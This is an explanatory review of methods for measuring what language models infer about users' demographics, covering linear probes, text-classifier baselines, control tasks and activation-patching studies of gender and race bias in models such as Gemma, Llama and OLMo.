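Probe accuracy generally rises over the early layers and levels off or peaks in the middle or later ones. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the best results at layer 20 of 40 in Mistral's 24-billion-parameter Magistral, layer 33 of 40 in Qwen3-14B and layer 13 of 16 in OLMo2-1B. Picking the best of 40 layers and reporting its score on the same data slightly overstates accuracy. Averaging over a fixed set of layers avoids this, as does testing the chosen layer on new data. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) averaged over the last five layers.

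How researchers split the data matters more. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the examples into five parts and test on each part in turn after training on the other four. PRISM, a collection of real conversations, has about five conversations per participant. If one person's conversations were in both the training and the test parts, a probe could learn that a certain writer who likes cricket is 62 years old, and this would look like knowledge of age. Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) therefore kept all of a participant's conversations in the same part. Robbani went further and tested each probe on a demographic group missing from its training data. Robbani also chose the penalty strength without that group, so that the test data wouldn't influence the probe.

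A probe's score needs a baseline, because if 70% of users are under 35, a probe that always predicts "under 35" is right 70% of the time. Neplenbroek and colleagues used macro F1. For each group, it combines the share of members the probe finds with the share of its predictions for that group that are correct. It then averages the groups with equal weight, so a probe that always predicts the largest group scores badly.

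The probes, trained on Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored much lower on real conversations than on role-played ones. They generally did better than random guessing and than always choosing the largest group, but only in some later layers. The best macro F1 scores were around 40 out of 100 with all groups included and around 70 with two groups of equal size, where guessing would give about 50. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to read.

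Chen and colleagues had better results with real people. In their user study, the probes were right 78% of the time after six turns. In the 2025 follow-up, probes trained only on role-played conversations predicted the self-reported gender of Reddit commenters with 89.5% accuracy. The models, attributes and group sizes differ between these studies, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a probe's accuracy above 90% on generated conversations is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary ones.

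### Users who have given no cue

A probe with only the classes "female" and "male" must output one of them even when the user's message gives no evidence of gender, such as a question about how to boil an egg. The output then reflects the probe's default, as with the neutral question that gave "male" at 0.94. Neplenbroek and colleagues added a "no information" class in 2025 to avoid this.

They trained these probes only on short introductions, some of which stated an attribute ("Hi, I am a latina") and some of which did not ("Hello, can I ask you some questions?"). They used between 442 and 1,282 introductions per attribute and followed each with Chen and colleagues' sentence "I think the race of this user is" or its equivalent. No introduction mentioned food or hobbies, so if a probe later predicted "Asian" for a user who talked about miso soup, that association had to come from the model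 under study and not from the probe's training data. Probes trained on role-played conversations could have learned such associations from the conversations themselves.

Within the training data, the probes reached 100% accuracy within the first half of the layers in all three models, which is unsurprising when at least 90% of the introductions name the group. The 14,000 templated conversations were a harder test. In these, the researchers inserted the same sentence after the introduction and after one, three and six further rounds.

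The probes did not always predict "no information" in these longer conversations, even when the user had stated no attribute. After six rounds about bread, water and similar neutral topics, Gemma-2-9B's age probe predicted "child" every time, and Llama-3.1-8B's did so in 90% of cases. Gemma's gender probe predicted "female" in 36% of these conversations, "male" in 61%, and almost never "no information". Gemma may come to represent these users as having a gender. But the probes were trained only on introductions, so an activation from the end of a long conversation may fall on one side of the boundary for reasons unrelated to the user. Gemma's results can therefore be interpreted only as differences from the neutral conversations.

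### Stated identity and stereotypes

When users stated their attribute and then discussed neutral topics, the probes still predicted it correctly after six rounds in most cases. The numbers are percentages, and all twelve started at 100:

| | Age | Gender | Race | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.6 | 94.4 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 99.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 66.6 | 44.1 | 74.5 | 92.2 |

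A drop can mean that the model has lost the information, or that it now stores it in a form the probe does not detect. Neplenbroek and colleagues also compared the probabilities the model assigned to each group's name after the same inserted sentence, which helps to tell these explanations apart. This measure needs no training, so it cannot fail in the way a probe can. By this measure, OLMo still favoured the user's stated gender in 90.4% of conversations, compared with 44.1% for the probe. Much of the drop for gender therefore seems to come from the probe.

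Stereotyped interests had a large effect on some models when the user had not stated a demographic. After six rounds of Asian-associated topics, Gemma's probe predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral ones. For Hispanic-associated topics, the rate rose from 0 to 89%. Llama's rates rose from 0 to 24.6% for Asian-associated topics and from 0 to 53.8% for Hispanic-associated ones. OLMo's probe never predicted "Asian". Here too, the probe can miss a change in the model. It never predicted "female" for OLMo after female-associated topics, even though the share of conversations in which "female" was the model's most probable gender rose from 16.4% to 74.4%.

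The size of these probe shifts did not match the change in the models' answers. Gemma, despite its 98.8% probe result, named Asian as the user's only group in 0.2% of its answers to indirect questions. Llama did so in 25.8%, up from 2.1% after neutral conversations. The keyword count behind these answer percentages misses some cases, including answers where Gemma mentioned Lunar New Year without naming a group. Even so, the probe results would have led a researcher to expect a larger effect on Gemma's answers than on Llama's.

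Stereotypes could also override what users had said about themselves. When white users discussed Asian-associated interests with Gemma, its probe predicted "white" in 32% of conversations and "Asian" in 68%. For Black users with Hispanic-associated interests, it predicted "Black" in 24% and "Hispanic" in 74%. When Black or Asian users discussed white-associated interests, however, the probe still predicted their stated race in at least 97% of conversations. Llama's probe mostly predicted the stated race, but it predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations where interests and stated gender conflicted.

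The two internal measures sometimes disagree here as well. For white users with Asian-associated interests, Llama's probe predicted "white" in only 43% of conversations, although "white" was the model's most probable word in all of them. The word probabilities are therefore worth checking before concluding from a probe that a stereotype has replaced a stated identity.

### Other people in the text, and transfer to indirect cues

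Neplenbroek and colleagues' introductions mention only the user, so a probe could score 100% by detecting the word "Black" anywhere in the text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's 2,500 training prompts each state the user's gender, race and class. They also include third parties, such as a poor user's rich neighbour, so the probe has to use whatever in the activation connects the attribute to the user.

Other features of the dataset guard against other shortcuts:

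- All combinations of gender, race and class were equally common. If most of the rich users had been white, a class probe could have learned race.
- A quarter of the prompts were translations into ten languages, so that the probe would not depend on English words.
- Another 500 prompts were factual questions and coding tasks that revealed nothing about the user. Their role is less clear, because the classifiers had only two classes and the paper does not say which label these prompts received.

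The researchers reported the AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. At the best layer, the AUC was at least 0.99 for the three larger models and 0.921 for OLMo2-1B. It stayed high when users revealed their gender indirectly ("as a husband") and when the text was written to make it easy to confuse the user with someone else ("I'm poor, but my rich neighbor thinks I'm wealthy").

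They then applied the same probes, without further training, to users who mentioned only a name, a job or a preference. In Magistral, the gender probe separated typically female from typically male first names with an AUC of 0.989, and the race probe separated surnames common among Black Americans from those common among white Americans with an AUC of 0.984. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would not reveal a default towards "male".

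The researchers compared the probes' average readings for 50 occupations with US labour statistics. For the share of women in each job, the rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.79 and 0.87 in the three larger models. For class and hourly wages, it was only 0.40 to 0.70. They also used 59 items, including sports, foods and vehicles, that 398 Americans had placed on scales of gender, race and class in an earlier survey. The probes on GPT-OSS-20B put 80.3% of item pairs in the same order as the survey for gender and race, and 68.3% for class, compared with 50% by chance. The class readings were close to chance for some categories, such as clothes (51.2%) and music (52.6%).

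This transfer is stronger evidence than a high score on the training task. The probes were trained on users who said "I'm a woman", and nothing in that data connected nursing with women. The connection must already exist in the model, probably because it is common in its training text. For OLMo2-1B, whose training data is public, the probe's gender reading for each job correlated at 0.795 with the share of women among people described as doing that job in a sample of the data.

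The transfer is less certain evidence of what the model infers about the user. When someone says "I work as a nanny", the reading moves towards "female" either because the model has inferred something about this user or because the word "nanny" itself has a component along the gender direction. The training prompts included third parties, which makes the second explanation less likely for stated attributes, but the occupation prompts mentioned only the user's own job. A simple test would be to give the job to a neighbour instead. If the reading moved just as far, the probe would be measuring the word's associations rather than an inference about the user.

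## Checking whether a probe reads more than the wording

A probe can be highly accurate even if the model has inferred nothing about its user. Suppose the older users in a set of role-played conversations write about pensions and grandchildren, and the teenagers write about homework. A probe can learn to recognise traces of these words in the activations. A classifier that only counts words in the raw text could also tell the two groups apart.

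In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg tested whether probes read more than the wording, using the role-played conversations on which Chen and colleagues trained theirs. Simple text classifiers predicted the users' attributes with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.98, about the same as the probes.

A model computes its activations from the input, so they can't contain more information about the user than the conversation does. Comparing a probe with a simple text classifier therefore tests whether the model adds anything that the classifier couldn't learn from the same training examples. This could be knowledge from the model's training, such as which sports are more popular with women, or an inference that combines several parts of the conversation.

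### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg places each probe score between two reference points. The *floor* is the score that a simple description of the input already allows, and the *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The difference between them is the *headroom*. The normalised score, U, is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

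A probe that matches the floor has a U of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a U of 1. A negative U means the probe did worse than the simple description.

For the user attributes, this description used single words, pairs of adjacent words and sequences of two to four characters, and gave more weight to those that occur in few conversations. Garg trained several kinds of classifier on these features, and a linear classifier did best for every attribute.

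The ceiling is harder to estimate because nobody knows how well an ideal reader could do. Garg set it to 1, which makes a positive U too small if the true ceiling is lower. U could also be too large, because a better text classifier would raise the floor.

For the gender probe that Chen and colleagues used for reading, the score is 0.94 and the floor 0.92:

U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

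Garg reports 0.27, presumably from unrounded values. The result is very uncertain either way, because the 95% confidence interval for the floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, and U would be 0.45 at the lower end and 0 at the upper end.

The other attributes gave similar results for both the reading probes and the control probes, which did not use the added sentence about the attribute.

| Attribute | Floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | U | Control probe | U |
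|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.96 | −0.78 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | −0.24 | 0.93 | −1.17 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.95 | −0.43 |

Every reading probe falls within the floor's interval, and every control probe falls below the floor itself. The large negative values of U exaggerate these shortfalls. For education, the control probe is only four points below the floor, but the headroom is about three points, so U drops below −1. Garg therefore relies on the raw scores, which is sensible whenever the headroom is this small.

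The cues are in what the role-played users write. Text classifiers that saw only the users' turns did about as well as those that saw the whole conversation, at 0.91 to 0.98. Garg also trained classifiers on the conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested them on those from Llama-2. Accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status, which Garg attributes partly to the style of the generating model. But classifiers trained and tested on Llama-2 conversations scored only 0.93, 0.77 and 0.97. Training on GPT-3.5 conversations instead lowered accuracy by five, one and seven points, so most of what the classifiers had learned carried over.

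Garg concludes only that the probe scores cannot establish that LLaMa2Chat-13B has a user model, not that it lacks one. The models wrote these conversations to reflect each attribute, so the text reveals the label by design. Garg suggests testing on data where the wording does not cue the attribute. But if the text contained no cues at all, the language model could not infer the attribute either. A workable test would use cues that a text classifier could not have learned from the training examples.

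Garg's analysis of published probes that predict whether a statement is true shows why such a test is useful. On statements that compare two numbers, a text classifier scored 0.97 to 0.99, leaving a probe almost no room to do better. When Garg trained the classifier on those statements and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.49, or chance. The published probes scored 0.97 on the same transfer, which gives a U of 0.94.

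### How far the possible replies go

Probe accuracy rises over the early layers, but this could happen even if the model only carried the words along and never worked out the attribute. Before the first layer, the activation at the last position contains only the last token. Attention then brings in information from earlier words, so accuracy would rise even if that information were only a rough count of gendered words. The text classifier has the whole conversation from the start, and the probes did not clearly beat it.

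Averaging activations over all positions avoids part of this problem, because every word then counts from the beginning. With this method, Van Koevering and Field reached a peak accuracy of 0.988 for women-associated phrasing and 0.717 for the gender of the name in a sign-off. They infer that the network represents the name's gender more weakly, which would fit the finding that it did not affect the responses. The difference could also come from the measurement, because a single name has little weight in an average over the whole prompt, while the phrasing includes surface features such as "maybe" and "we" that a word counter should also detect.

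Interventions are better evidence that a probe reads more than the wording, but they don't settle the question. Chen and colleagues changed the model's answers by steering with the control probes, which scored below the text classifier's floor on all four attributes. Steering evidently can work even when a probe doesn't beat a text classifier. This shows that the model's output responds to these directions, but a direction learned from wording could have the same effect. Pushing the activations toward talk of pensions and grandchildren might produce answers that suit an older person, whether or not the model represents the user's age. Steering also doesn't show that the activations move along these directions in an ordinary conversation, without intervention.

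The probes also worked on real people, both in Chen and colleagues' user study and on Reddit comments in their follow-up. This is good evidence that the probes learned more than the quirks of role-played text. To show that they learned more than wording, researchers would have to train a text classifier on the same role-played conversations and test it on the same people. That classifier might also work, since Garg's classifiers mostly still worked on text from a different generator.

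The probe and the text classifier may also reach the same accuracy with different information. *Conditional probing*, which Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2021, can test this. Researchers train one classifier on the text features and another on the text features plus the activations, and the gain in accuracy shows what the activations add. This is fairer to the control probes, because the last position may have lost some of the wording while containing something the text classifier misses.

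Garg tried the method on a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello, in which discs change colour during play. The simple features recorded who had placed each disc, but not whether it had since changed colour. When the probe labelled squares "black" or "white", adding activations to these features changed accuracy by −0.001. When it labelled them "mine" or "theirs", from the viewpoint of the player to move, adding activations raised accuracy by 0.18. The activations contained the information, but a linear probe could read it only with the second set of labels. A demographic probe could fail for the same reason if the model represents users in terms other than the researchers' categories.

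### From stated attributes to natural conversations

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Ali Holmov and colleagues tested directly whether probes transfer to new data. They made 15,000 prompts by placing a statement about the user before an ordinary task, for example "Hi! I don't have much money" before a question about income tax. They trained linear probes on these prompts, then tested them on new tasks with the same kind of statement and on conversations from existing collections. They also trained probes on those conversations, using the model's own beliefs about the user, obtained with multiple-choice questions, as labels.

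The scores are macro F1, averaged over 13 attributes. Chance is about 0.34.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on statements | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Trained on statements, tested on conversations | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Trained and tested on conversations | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Trained on conversations, tested on statements | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

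The probes trained on statements lost most of their accuracy in the conversations. Their improvement over chance was 25% of that achieved by the conversation-trained probes for Llama, 13% for Qwen and 17% for OLMo. A general bias toward one answer, such as "male", can't explain the whole drop, because it wouldn't affect the AUC, which was also low at 0.65 to 0.66.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that stated cues can produce different representations than natural conversation does. This is less certain for demographics because of several features of the experiment. Only five of the 13 attributes are demographic, and the others include trust in AI and emotional state. The "natural" collection combines about 27,000 ordinary conversations with about 31,000 adversarial prompts, which try to get a model to misbehave. The probes also differ from those Neplenbroek and colleagues trained in 2025,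 which had a "no information" class.

### Self-reported demographics in real conversations

In their 2026 study of real conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same kind of data, so the probes did not have to transfer to a different kind. Even so, the best scores were only about 0.4 with all groups included, and Gemma-3-12B generally stayed below 0.3 on the Community Alignment Dataset. The probes did better on pairs of equal-sized groups, but the researchers had chosen some of these pairs to be far apart, such as PRISM users aged 18 to 24 and those over 55, or PRISM users who were native English speakers and those who were not fluent.

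The two baselines are random guessing and always choosing the largest group. Neither uses the text, so even the modest gains over them could come from wording or topics that are more common in one group.

Low scores may reflect how little the conversations reveal about users, rather than how poorly the models represent them. A request for a soup recipe, for example, may reveal almost nothing about the user's religion. Neplenbroek and colleagues also gave the PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a larger model, and told it to choose the user's group for seven attributes. It outperformed a baseline that always chose the largest group on only two attributes, gender (an F1 of 58.6 against 49.8, out of 100) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). Kimi K2.6 never predicted that a user was 55 or older, so it is an imperfect test of what the conversations reveal, but its results suggest that many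 of them contain little to infer from.

Garg demonstrates the effect of a falling ceiling in an artificial task where the ceiling is known exactly. With noisier data, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The share of the headroom that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower score was not evidence of a worse representation.

### Whether the labels explain the difference

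Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also trained their probes on stated attributes, yet the probes transferred well to first names. One difference is that, for testing, they labelled each name with the gender usually associated with it, while Holmov and colleagues used the model's beliefs as labels and Neplenbroek and colleagues used what people reported about themselves.

The maximum accuracy a probe can reach depends on the choice of label. A model's belief depends only on the conversation and the question put to the model, so in principle the model's activations could predict it perfectly. A person's self-report can be predicted only to the extent that the person has revealed it. This can help explain why probes for beliefs did better in real text than probes for self-reports, though the two studies also used different attributes and conversations.

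A mismatch between labels is a less convincing explanation for the failed transfer. The conversation-trained probes had learned to predict beliefs but still scored 0.58 to 0.72 on what users had stated, so the two kinds of label must overlap considerably. If the mismatch were the only problem, the statement-trained probes should have scored higher than about 0.4.

The training data seem at least as important. Holmov and colleagues used four sentences for each group, whereas Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's training prompts were far more varied. A first name is also a much stronger cue than most of what people write to a chatbot. Different cues for the same group may also have different effects inside a model, since Tonneau and colleagues found that they often change its answers in different ways. Names and explicit labels had the most similar effects in that study, but both came in the same format,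 as a note in the model's memory. The cleanest way to isolate the role of labels would be to score one probe twice on the same conversations, once against self-reports and once against the model's beliefs.

### A probe that beat the text baseline

*Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* reports a clear advantage for probes over wording. Its dataset has 903 generated prompts that ask for help with high-stakes decisions. Each mentions demographic information, either as an incidental administrative detail or in a way that subtly makes it relevant to the decision. The probes had to distinguish the two kinds in prompts from a different generator than the one that produced their training data. They reached an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.82 for a classifier that counts words and 0.71 to 0.72 for sentence embeddings. With a ceiling of 1, U is (0.93 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about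 0.61.

The probes detect how a prompt presents demographic information, not who the user is. The result is still useful because it shows that probes can beat a text baseline on a closely related subject, in a test where the baseline can't rely on patterns specific to one generator.

Results from other subjects vary. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), on detecting harmful requests, simple word-based classifiers scored between 0.84 and 1.00 and rivalled the probes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-based classifier trained on synthetic data did significantly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets. High accuracy on synthetic data therefore does not predict whether a probe will beat a text classifier elsewhere.

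### Control tasks

A probe can also learn the task from its training labels instead of reading something the model already represents. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A language model has no reason to represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word has which label. If a probe scores 0.95 on the real task and 0.90 on the control task, memorisation could account for most of its success. If the control score were 0.55, the 0.95 would be much stronger evidence that the probe reads something the model represents.

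A control task needs random labels for something that recurs, such as a cue. If whole conversations get random labels instead, memorising them doesn't help the probe with new conversations, because each conversation appears only once. The probe will then score at chance unless information has leaked between the training and test data, so this is a good check for leaks.

Holmov and colleagues' statements would suit this check. Gender has three classes with four sentences each, and the description of the test mentions new tasks but not new sentences. Researchers could divide the 12 sentences into three arbitrary groups and train a probe to predict the group. The probe would probably do very well, because each activation has 4,096 numbers. If it did, the original score of 0.98 or more would show little beyond the ability to recognise 12 sentences.

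*Beyond Tokens in Language Models* (2025) compares probes' performance at predicting a text's genre with their performance on a control task that uses random labels. The probes did better on the real labels, with a macro F1 of up to 0.98 on synthetic texts and 0.71 on a second dataset with more categories. A text baseline is still needed, because words such as "pension" can help predict real age labels in new conversations but not random ones. A probe could therefore pass the control task and still detect nothing beyond the wording.

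### Checks to look for in a probing study

- The study should include text baselines trained and tested on the same examples as the probe, preferably of several kinds. *Represented but misread* (2026), which examines what models represent about a text's authorship, used four: character sequences, word sequences, 14 surface statistics such as text length and punctuation, and a probe on the average token vector before the first layer.
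- The test data should come from new sources. The same study held out whole groups of texts with a common source. For demographics, this means new people, and also new cue phrases if the researchers wrote the cues.
- Some test cases should have misleading wording, such as a woman asking which football boots to buy her husband. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that predict which capabilities a request requires. On 220 misleading requests, the probes were right 79% of the time, against about 62% for text baselines.
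- When the probe and the text baseline score about the same, the researchers should report how much accuracy the activations add to the text features, with a confidence interval.
- The test data should play no part in choosing the layer. *Why2Speak* (2026), on how models decide whether to speak or stay silent, made this choice entirely within the training data. *Represented but misread* compared models at a fixed depth, two thirds of the way through the network.

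## Finding the layers that matter by activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. It can test whether the model's answer depends on the information a probe detects, which the probe itself can't show.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to gender bias in transformers in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a cause has its effect. Suppose a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, which also affects their recovery. The drug then affects recovery both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which statisticians call the mediator. Vig and colleagues treated individual neurons and attention heads as mediators between the prompt and the output.

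Their example prompt is "The nurse said that". A GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find a neuron's indirect effect, the researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it had for "man". For the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

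In the 12-layer version of GPT-2, changing ten attention heads had as much effect as changing all 144. The first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5, while the neurons with the strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer.

In their 2025 follow-up, Chen and colleagues measured how a user's attributes change a probe's reading and, separately, how moving activations along the probe's direction changes the answer. This tests whether the direction can influence the output. They called the procedure "causal mediation analysis", but it does not compare layers by patching.

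### Three forward passes

A forward pass is one run of the network from the prompt to the probabilities for the next token. To patch a demographic cue, researchers need a matched pair of conversations and three passes:

1. Run the cued conversation and save the activation at one layer and position.
2. Run the neutral conversation and record the output.
3. Run the neutral conversation again, replacing the activation at that layer and position with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.

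If copying an activation from the cued run into the neutral run moves the output toward that of the cued run, the activation is enough to produce part of the cue's effect. Copying the corresponding activation from the neutral run into the cued run tests whether the effect depends on the activation it replaces.

Yan and colleagues repeated the third pass for every layer of their five models. They replaced the residual stream at the last token, just after the layer's attention block (x_mid in the formula for a transformer layer). To compare outputs they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). For two distributions p and q with the average m = (p + q) / 2, it is

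JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

where KL(p‖m), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of p(t) · log(p(t) / m(t)) over all tokens t. The JSD is 0 for identical distributions and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. KL on its own can become enormous when a token is likely in one run and almost impossible in the other, such as the start of a film title that the model recommends only after the cues.

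The *normalized indirect effect* (NIE) is the share of the cue's effect that the patch reproduces:

NIE = 1 − JSD(patched, cued) / (D + 0.005)

Here D is the baseline divergence between the cued and neutral outputs. Suppose D is 0.20 and the patch reduces the distance to the cued output to 0.05:

NIE = 1 − 0.05 / 0.205 ≈ 0.76

The patch reproduced about three quarters of the difference. Yan and colleagues set negative scores to 0, so a layer that helps in some conversations and hurts in others can still have a high average score.

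The constant 0.005 prevents division by values close to zero, but it also gives a positive score to patches that do nothing. Such a patch leaves the distance to the cued output at D and scores 0.005 / (D + 0.005), which is only 0.02 when D is 0.20 but 0.5 when D is 0.005. Yan and colleagues removed the worst cases by leaving out the 40% of conversations with the smallest D in each condition. The remaining 60% can still have the same problem where a cue barely changes the output. However, a patch that does nothing gets the same score at every layer, so the constant distorts the scores more than the ranking of the layers.

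Yan and colleagues ranked the layers by average NIE. They kept the top ten to study the cue's internal signal and only the top two for their later ablation. Two other divergence measures gave top-ten lists that shared seven to nine layers with the original, so the ranking does not depend much on the choice of JSD.

The score depends on a single token, the start of the first film title, while the behavioural measures cover five films. In the high-divergence examples that the researchers inspected, 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of the divergence, and these were the first pieces of titles associated with the cued group. The score therefore seems to reflect the beginning of the recommendation.

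### How the internal difference tracked the recommendations

Yan and colleagues then asked whether a larger internal difference goes with a larger change in the films. For each pair of conversations they calculated

s = |a_cued − a_neutral| / |a_request|

where a_request is the activation when the model sees only the request for films. Dividing by its length makes layers with different typical sizes comparable. They averaged s over the ten chosen layers and correlated it, across the 50 pairs in each condition, with the semantic distance between the two film lists and with the shift in the share of films associated with the cued group.

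| Cue | Correlation with semantic distance | Correlation with group-associated films |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.49 to 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| Child | 0.39 to 0.71 | 0.48 to 0.80 |
| White | 0.34 at most | 0.18 in the only model with enough variation |

The ranges cover the five models. The highest correlation was 0.87, for Asian-associated cues and semantic distance in Llama-3-8B. Across the 45 combinations of model and condition, the correlation tended to be stronger where the recommendations had shifted more (a rank correlation of 0.54).

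The weak results for White-associated cues are consistent with s tracking behaviour, but don't strongly confirm it. If the share of White-associated films hardly varies between conversations, any internal measure would have little variation to track.

The size of a difference also does not indicate its content. In Mistral-7B, s for male-associated cues correlated at 0.37 with semantic distance but at −0.16 with the share of male-associated films. The model's recommendations changed along with its state, but not toward the stereotype.

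The pattern held only partly for other requests. With layers chosen separately for each request, the correlation between s and group-associated content in Llama-3-8B for Black-associated cues was 0.85 for films, 0.78 for articles and 0.67 for books. For female-associated cues, it was 0.66 for films, −0.10 for articles and 0.17 for books.

### Patient gender and race in OLMo-7B

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, looked for a patient's demographics, not the user's. They asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to write short descriptions of patients with a given disease. The patient was female in 98% of the descriptions for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and 94% of those for multiple sclerosis. The real shares in US studies are about 64% and 76%.

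The activation they copied came from a separate prompt, "The patient is Male". They took the output of the MLP block at the word "Male" and put it in place of the MLP output at one token of the case-writing prompt, at the same layer. They did this for each token and layer, and measured the result with the *rewrite score*, which Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had used for edits to facts stored in a model:

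rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability that the model gives the patient's gender as "Male". The prompt included an instruction to begin the answer with "Gender:" so that this word would come at a fixed place. If a patch raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.55, the score is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5, half of the largest possible increase.

The score, averaged over six diseases that the model associated with women, was highest at layer 18, at the last token of the disease's name. Patching there at normal strength did not reverse the gender in full descriptions of sarcoidosis and multiple sclerosis patients. Multiplying the copied activation by two or more made every patient male. The text stayed about as predictable to another language model as before, so the patch had not visibly damaged it.

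The scaling weakens the claim about location, because a doubled activation may be larger than any the model produces at that point on its own. The result shows that a signal at layer 18 *can* set the patient's gender, but not that the model normally sets it there.

In another of their experiments, which is closer to a matched pair, the researchers copied the unscaled activation for preeclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, into an otherwise identical prompt about colon cancer. The share of female patients rose from 8% to 96%. The model evidently attaches gender to some disease names, and this information has a strong effect from layer 18.

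The signal also worked outside medicine. Ahsan and colleagues copied the activation for "prostate" into sentences such as "The nurse was fired because", which the model had continued with "she". They used 20 of these sentences to choose a scaling factor of five. In 25 of the remaining 26, the patch changed the pronoun to "he".

Race was harder to locate. Patches had an effect at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20. Before patching, OLMo described 74% of hepatitis B patients as Asian, 10% as White, 2% as Black and 1% as Hispanic. The table gives the share of patients with the intended race after patching. The wide window also covers up to five neighbouring layers on each side.

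| Intended race | Layer 4 | Layer 4, doubled | Layer 4, wide window | Layer 19 | Layer 19, doubled | Layer 19, wide window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 72% | 88% | 73% | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| White | 13% | 48% | 61% | 17% | 26% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 98% | 99% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 97% |

Ahsan and colleagues conclude that information about race is more dispersed than information about gender, because patching several layers together helped. The benefit was clearest for Hispanic patients at layer 19. At layer 4, however, patching one layer at normal strength was enough for Hispanic patients, and patching one layer at double strength worked better than the wide window for Black patients. Narrower windows around layer 4 even reduced the share of Black patients from 72% to 8% and 12%.

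Results from patching a window of layers are also hard to interpret. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that patching several layers at once can inflate a result, because the patched layers may together do something that none does alone, or may block the original information. It recommends trying single layers first. The hepatitis B results are good evidence that race can enter at more than one depth, but weaker evidence that the model spreads it across all the layers in between.

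### Using a patch to test for bias in depression risk

Ahsan and colleagues then used patching to assign a demographic to patients in real hospital notes. They selected 1,000 hospital-stay summaries that were for women with anxiety and didn't mention depression, and asked OLMo whether the patient was at risk of depression. For the gender test, they first replaced words such as "female" and "she" with "patient".

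Unlike in the search for layer 18, the researchers copied the whole residual-stream activation, not just the MLP output, and inserted it at the last token of the prompt. After trying settings on 100 summaries, they used layer 18 for gender and layer 20 for race, both with a scaling factor of two.

| Comparison | Difference in predicted risk, patched | Difference when the prompt states the group |
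|---|---|---|
| Female minus male | 3.5 points (± 2.2) | 3.6 points |
| Black minus White | 8.25 points (± 5.8) | 4.3 points |

The patched figures are averages over four wordings of the question. In the wordings that also asked for the patient's demographic, the model named the intended gender about 95% of the time and the intended race about 78% of the time.

For gender, two quite different interventions gave nearly the same gap, which is reassuring. For race, the patch gave a gap almost twice as large, but the results vary too much between wordings to conclude much from that. The patch might also add something besides race, since the word "Black" has many other associations. A comparison with other copied words would help to separate these from race.

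In a similar test on ranked lists of diagnoses, the correct diagnosis moved by 0.24 places on average between male and female patients and by 0.08 between Black and White patients. Each comparison used only one medical case, so the result may not hold for others.

### Early layers for gendered phrasing

Van Koevering and Field patched the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B using their 1,034 pairs of prompts, each with a women-associated and a men-associated version. At each layer, they replaced the activations from the women-associated version with those from the men-associated version, then calculated the KL divergence between the patched and original outputs.

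The divergence was highest in layers 0 to 7, at about 6.4 to 6.6, and fell to 5.9 at layer 15 and 5.4 at layer 22. The researchers conclude that the early layers contribute most to the effect of phrasing.

The curve is fairly flat, which weakens this conclusion. Layer 22 has 83% of the highest value, and the values for individual prompts vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 in the top layers. A bigger problem is that the measure records how far the output moved away from the original, not whether it moved toward the output for men-associated phrasing. A patch that turned the answer into nonsense would therefore score very well. Calculating the distance to the men-associated output, as the NIE does for the cued output, would fix this with the same data.

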